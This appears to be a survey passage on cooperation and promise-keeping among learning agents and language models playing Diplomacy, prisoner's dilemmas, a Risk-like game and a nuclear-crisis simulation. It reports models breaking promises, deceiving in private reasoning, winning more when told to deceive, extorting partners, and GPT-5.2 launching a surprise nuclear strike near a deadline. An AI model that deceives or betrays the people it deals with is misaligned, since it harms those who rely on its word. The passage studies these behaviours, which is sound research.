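A tit-for-tat player reacts to a defection in the next round, but its policy stays the same. In the LOLA experiments, policies changed only between games. Kramár's punishers reacted within a game but never learned. The agent tuned to break agreements changed between games, while its opponents stayed fixed. That experiment therefore shows how an agent adapts to a fixed threat, but not whether the threat would remain if the punishers learned too.

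Cicero's league games were anonymous, so human partners could react to a betrayal during a game but could not use what they learned about Cicero in the next one. In self-play, the other players were copies of Cicero whose policies were also changing, and ordinary reinforcement learning could have trained them not to retaliate when doing so hurt their own results. The fixed human anchor policy may have prevented this, much as Kramár and colleagues prevented it by freezing the punishers' policies.

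In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of response can work together. They trained networks that read the whole history of a game, so they can adapt to a partner while playing. Each network played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which it faced. The networks learned to identify what kind of partner they had and to respond with whatever scored best.

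That flexibility left the networks open to extortion. When the researchers froze one of them and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorting networks trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through training. Networks trained on the full mixture also learned to cooperate, although their training did not calculate a partner's next learning step. Networks trained without the random strategies, or told whom they were playing, ended up defecting.

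One of the two training methods they used chooses actions with almost the same formula as piKL:

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(β · Q(a))

Here p(a) is the network's prediction of what it will do, and β has the same role as 1/λ. In Diplodocus and Cicero, the corresponding policy was based on human play and stayed fixed. In this work, the researchers retrained p on games produced by the improved policy, so the players could develop reciprocity without human examples.

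Even naive learners do not always defect. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of them, all playing each other and learning at the same time. The population ended in constant defection when every learner had the same learning rate, but settled on generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied enough. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, the learners soon stopped forgiving, and the outcome then depended on how many still reciprocated strongly. Slow learners still did, which gave the others a reason to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) had already proved that, under certain conditions, another common kind of learner can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy, though the proof applies only to self-play.

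Newer methods also need less information about the partner than LOLA did. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to serve as the learning rule. After training, its only inputs are the moves, its own policy and its own payoffs. It had the best average score in a tournament that included methods with access to their opponents' policies. However, 40% of its initial training was self-play, in which the researchers gave both players the average of their two scores. Some of its cooperation with copies of itself may therefore come from that shared reward rather than self-interest.

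Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that switches between a cooperative policy and a hostile one. In hostile mode it subtracts an estimate of the partner's value from its own, much as Kramár's punishers do. It can't see the partner's rewards, so it estimates that value by applying its own value function to the partner's position. One such agent led ordinary learners to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected, even after the researchers had stopped training it.

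Morri and colleagues considered only two-player games, where only the opponent could have defected and the punishment falls on that player alone. In Diplomacy, an army sent to punish a player who broke an agreement can no longer guard the border with anyone else.

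## General-purpose language models as Diplomacy players

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, can play Diplomacy from written instructions alone. It usually has no training in the game, no value function and no separate planner. If it keeps a promise, that must come from its general training, its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) or its reasoning during the game. Its training data may include plenty of human writing about trust and betrayal, but it has not learned through self-play how a betrayal affects the final score.

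### How a model receives the game

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built the software described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which lets ordinary language models play the full game with messages. Each turn, the model receives a description of the board that lists the neighbouring regions, the closest foreign units and the closest supply centres it could take for each of its units. It also receives past orders, its own goals, entries from its private diary, and a label for its relationship with each other player, from enemy to ally.

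The players then exchange three rounds of messages, in private or with everyone. Afterwards each model summarises the talks, lists the moves it has agreed to and states whether it intends to make them. Each model is told in its instructions that it will not see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so it may forget a promise that its summary leaves out. Cicero instead chose its orders first and then wrote messages to match.

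The prompt also pushes the model towards conquest. The standard version sets world domination as the goal and gives three tips, one of which is to expand aggressively. None is about keeping agreements. The prompt also includes the year the game will end.

### How often the models broke promises

Duffy and colleagues measured promise-keeping in four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four kinds. If it found several at once, the researchers kept the one with the highest confidence. A second copy compared each promise with France's next orders. It could count a promise as broken if France attacked the other player, helped someone else attack or did not do what it had promised.

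| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

Defence promises include non-aggression pacts. The paper gives the overall rates for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2, and the other two overall rates can be calculated from how often each model made each kind of promise.

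All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or give support, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were starting to weigh the strategic disadvantages of keeping promises, and broke the ones that would restrict them most. Frequent hold orders could also explain the pattern, because a player that orders all its units to hold keeps every promise of neutrality and breaks every promise of support. Many of the models tested, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half of the time.

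Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash, but this explains little of the gap in their rates of broken promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%. Most of the remaining gap comes from promises of defence and neutrality, which a model can keep without writing a difficult order. The results for these promises are the study's best sign that the models differ in how they treat a neighbour who trusts them. However, eight games is a small sample, because the promises within a game depend on the same neighbours and wars.

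Larger models generally played better, but the researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke promises. With only four models, they were unlikely to find one. The paper also contrasts Gemini-2.5-Flash as the larger model with Kimi-K2 as the smaller, but lists both as medium.

### What an automated judge can miss

Some of the broken promises were probably failed attempts to keep them. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders in the main tests. Orders to support another player's unit were especially hard to get right, because the prompt's list of possible orders left them out and the model had to work out the correct wording itself. When an order failed and a retry did not fix it, the unit held. A badly written order to support an ally could therefore be counted as a betrayal.

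The second judge's prompt contained only the promises and the later orders. France might promise in the first round of talks to support an English attack on Belgium, then guard Burgundy instead because England asked it to in the third round. France would have done what its ally wanted, but the prompt would show a promise of support and no support order. The first judge also had instructions to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as commitments, so a proposal that the other player turned down could later look like a broken promise.

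Other errors make the models look more reliable than they were. The judge checked only the next set of orders, so it could not detect when a model promised help for the following year and never gave it. It also could not detect when a model changed its plans without saying so, as Cicero often did.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three randomness settings. The judgments agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the same model is likely to make the same mistakes at all three settings, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. These rates are also shares of promises, so they can't be compared with the 0.8% found for Cicero, which was a share of all its messages.

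### How the opponent and the prompt matter

Kimi-K2 behaved very differently in two games. As France, it threatened a weaker model playing Italy in fall 1906 and demanded concessions. Italy gave way, but Kimi-K2 invaded it anyway in spring 1908. The diary passage that Duffy and colleagues quote covers the French units' positions and possible moves but does not mention how Italy or anyone else would respond. As Turkey, facing OpenAI's o3 as Russia, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself. Russia kept attacking and had eliminated Turkey by fall 1905.

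The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. That may be right, but the country and the position also differed. In addition, o3 made aggressive demands, and a model trained to be agreeable might give in to such demands from any opponent.

Agreements may have restrained o3. Without messages, it outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, which adds up years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, well within chance. The researchers had suspected that good relationships make a player reluctant to take territory from its allies. Such reluctance could have lowered o3's score, but talking may also have helped Kimi-K2, and the researchers did not count how often o3 passed up an ally's centre.

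The prompt can greatly change how a model plays. When researchers told Mistral-Small that holding never wins and that its units were conquistadors, its share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small, another small model, won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. The researchers did not measure promises under the new prompts, but a model that reacts this strongly to a few sentences might also keep more of its promises if the prompt mentioned the consequences of breaking them.

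Other researchers train language models specifically for Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues mention two such agents, Richelieu, which learns through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs little fine-tuning (further training on examples from the game). Self-play could teach a language model what tends to follow a betrayal, but it could also give the model the same trouble with human partners that DORA had.

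### How the models' messages differ from people's

A model might also be a poor ally because it doesn't talk like one. Li and colleagues sorted messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring, and voicing personal thoughts. They had three models write a reply in place of one of the players in 1,000 negotiations from their collection of 4,000 human games, then compared how often the models and the people used each tactic per sentence.

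Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human pattern. A smaller Llama model, trained on the output of a reasoning model, was furthest from it and differed most in discussing moves and sharing information. All three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. People also hedged, teased each other and revisited old agreements, while the models mostly made confident proposals.

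A model that offers less reassurance is not necessarily a worse player. When Li and colleagues controlled for message length, human players who reassured others more tended to gain slightly fewer supply centres.

Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages brought all three models closer to the human pattern, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Li and colleagues chose messages from turns on which the sender was gaining centres. Some of those gains must have come from stabs, so the models may have learned from friendly messages that people wrote just before attacking. Cicero's developers had tried to avoid this problem by pairing each message with an intent. Li and colleagues tested only single replies, so nobody knows whether the more human-sounding models would keep more promises over a whole game.

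### Talking to the same partner again and again

The effects of messages are easier to see in simpler games. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The models were not told how many rounds there would be. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent the other a non-binding, one-sentence message before every round.

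Across all four games, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The researchers compared play with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and cover story. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 combinations and less steady in five, all five of which presented the game as a social or team matter.

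In the prisoner's dilemma, messages also raised cooperation.

| Model | Changed action, no messages | Changed action, messages | Cooperated, no messages | Cooperated, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 43.7% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 71.8% | 82.3% |

The largest gains came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, both mostly alternated between cooperating and defecting, even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did, so the alternation was unlikely to be retaliation. For these two, messages may have done more to stop the alternation than to build trust. The gains of about 10 points for Falcon and Gemma better show how much messages help players that already behave sensibly.

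In a follow-up experiment, Lorè and colleagues found that the models compare what a partner says with what it does. They varied the partner's last action and whether its new message offered mutual benefit or put its own score first. All four models' next choices became less steady when the message clashed with the action, for example when a partner that had just defected proposed working together. Such comparisons could form the basis of a reputation, although here they covered only the previous round.

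Larger models can break nearly all their promises or none, depending on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one volunteer had to take a loss for the group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across the games.

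Some models became more honest once they had seen the results. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every copy of Claude broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer game, where the share of copies that broke their word rose from 10% to about a third. After each round the players rated how much they trusted each other, and their next prompts included those ratings. The improvement could come from learning that lying doesn't benefit them, but Shi and colleagues warn that it could also be a simple reaction to the wording of the prompt.

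Players in these games can break an announcement without betraying anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which saved everybody money.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested leading models in games played only once and found that they broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. They usually did so without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which looks more like pursuing the best payoff than planning to deceive.

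### Keeping agreements with rivals

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with people in a game closer to Diplomacy. The researchers designed a conquest game based on *Risk*, in which four players negotiate in private, deals are not binding, and the first to complete a secret objective wins. Forty people played a total of 82 games, and one person faced three language models in each game. Models also played against each other from the same starting positions.

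| Player | Agreements kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 41.5% |
| Average of six models | 70.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 44.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept significantly more agreements than people did and won about as often. But it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning.

The researchers then changed the prompt for one player at a time. Telling that player to deceive when necessary lowered the share of agreements it kept from 70.6% to 62.2% and raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. The other models evidently did not punish betrayal enough to offset its benefits, much like the negotiating agents that never responded to broken deals. A model that learned from such games would learn to lie more, whereas Cicero's developers had concluded that lying less worked better when playing with people.

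Telling a player to deal with only one partner raised the share of agreements it kept to 77.0%. Its win rate fell to 16.7%, though the drop could be due to chance. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that dealing with the same partner repeatedly makes a player more reliable. But a player with one partner also has fewer conflicting promises, and the instruction itself may imply that the player should be loyal.

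### Memory and deadlines

If a model keeps promises because it expects to lose trust by breaking them, it should break more of them when its partners forget quickly or when the game is about to end. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing the second prediction, using a simulated nuclear crisis between two states. Each turn, both players announced what they would do and then chose their actions. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

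GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation per game rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic attack. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn. Its opponent had expected a conventional attack because of that earlier restraint. This resembles a stab in fall 1908 in Diplomacy. However, Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different crisis scenarios, so the time limit was not the only thing that changed. Some of the escalation may also have occurred because the player was losing and had nothing left to protect.

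Payne's models retained recent actions best, but they also retained major betrayals, however old. This rule was the same in every game, so the results can't show what effect a forgetful opponent would have had. Duffy and colleagues removed past orders from the prompt in one test and found that Devstral-Small then wrote more successful orders. They did not check its promises, but removing past orders would also remove a player's record of a neighbour's attack two years before.

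Their software could test both predictions because it can replay a single turn many times, and 120 repetitions with a small model cost under $10. A researcher could take a position in which a stab is tempting and change only the final year in the prompt, say from 1908 to 1925. A second test could keep the year fixed and state in the prompt that the other players' diaries are erased after every turn. A model that stabs more often when the end is near or the diaries are erased is taking later consequences into account, while one that stabs equally often in all versions is probably following a habit.
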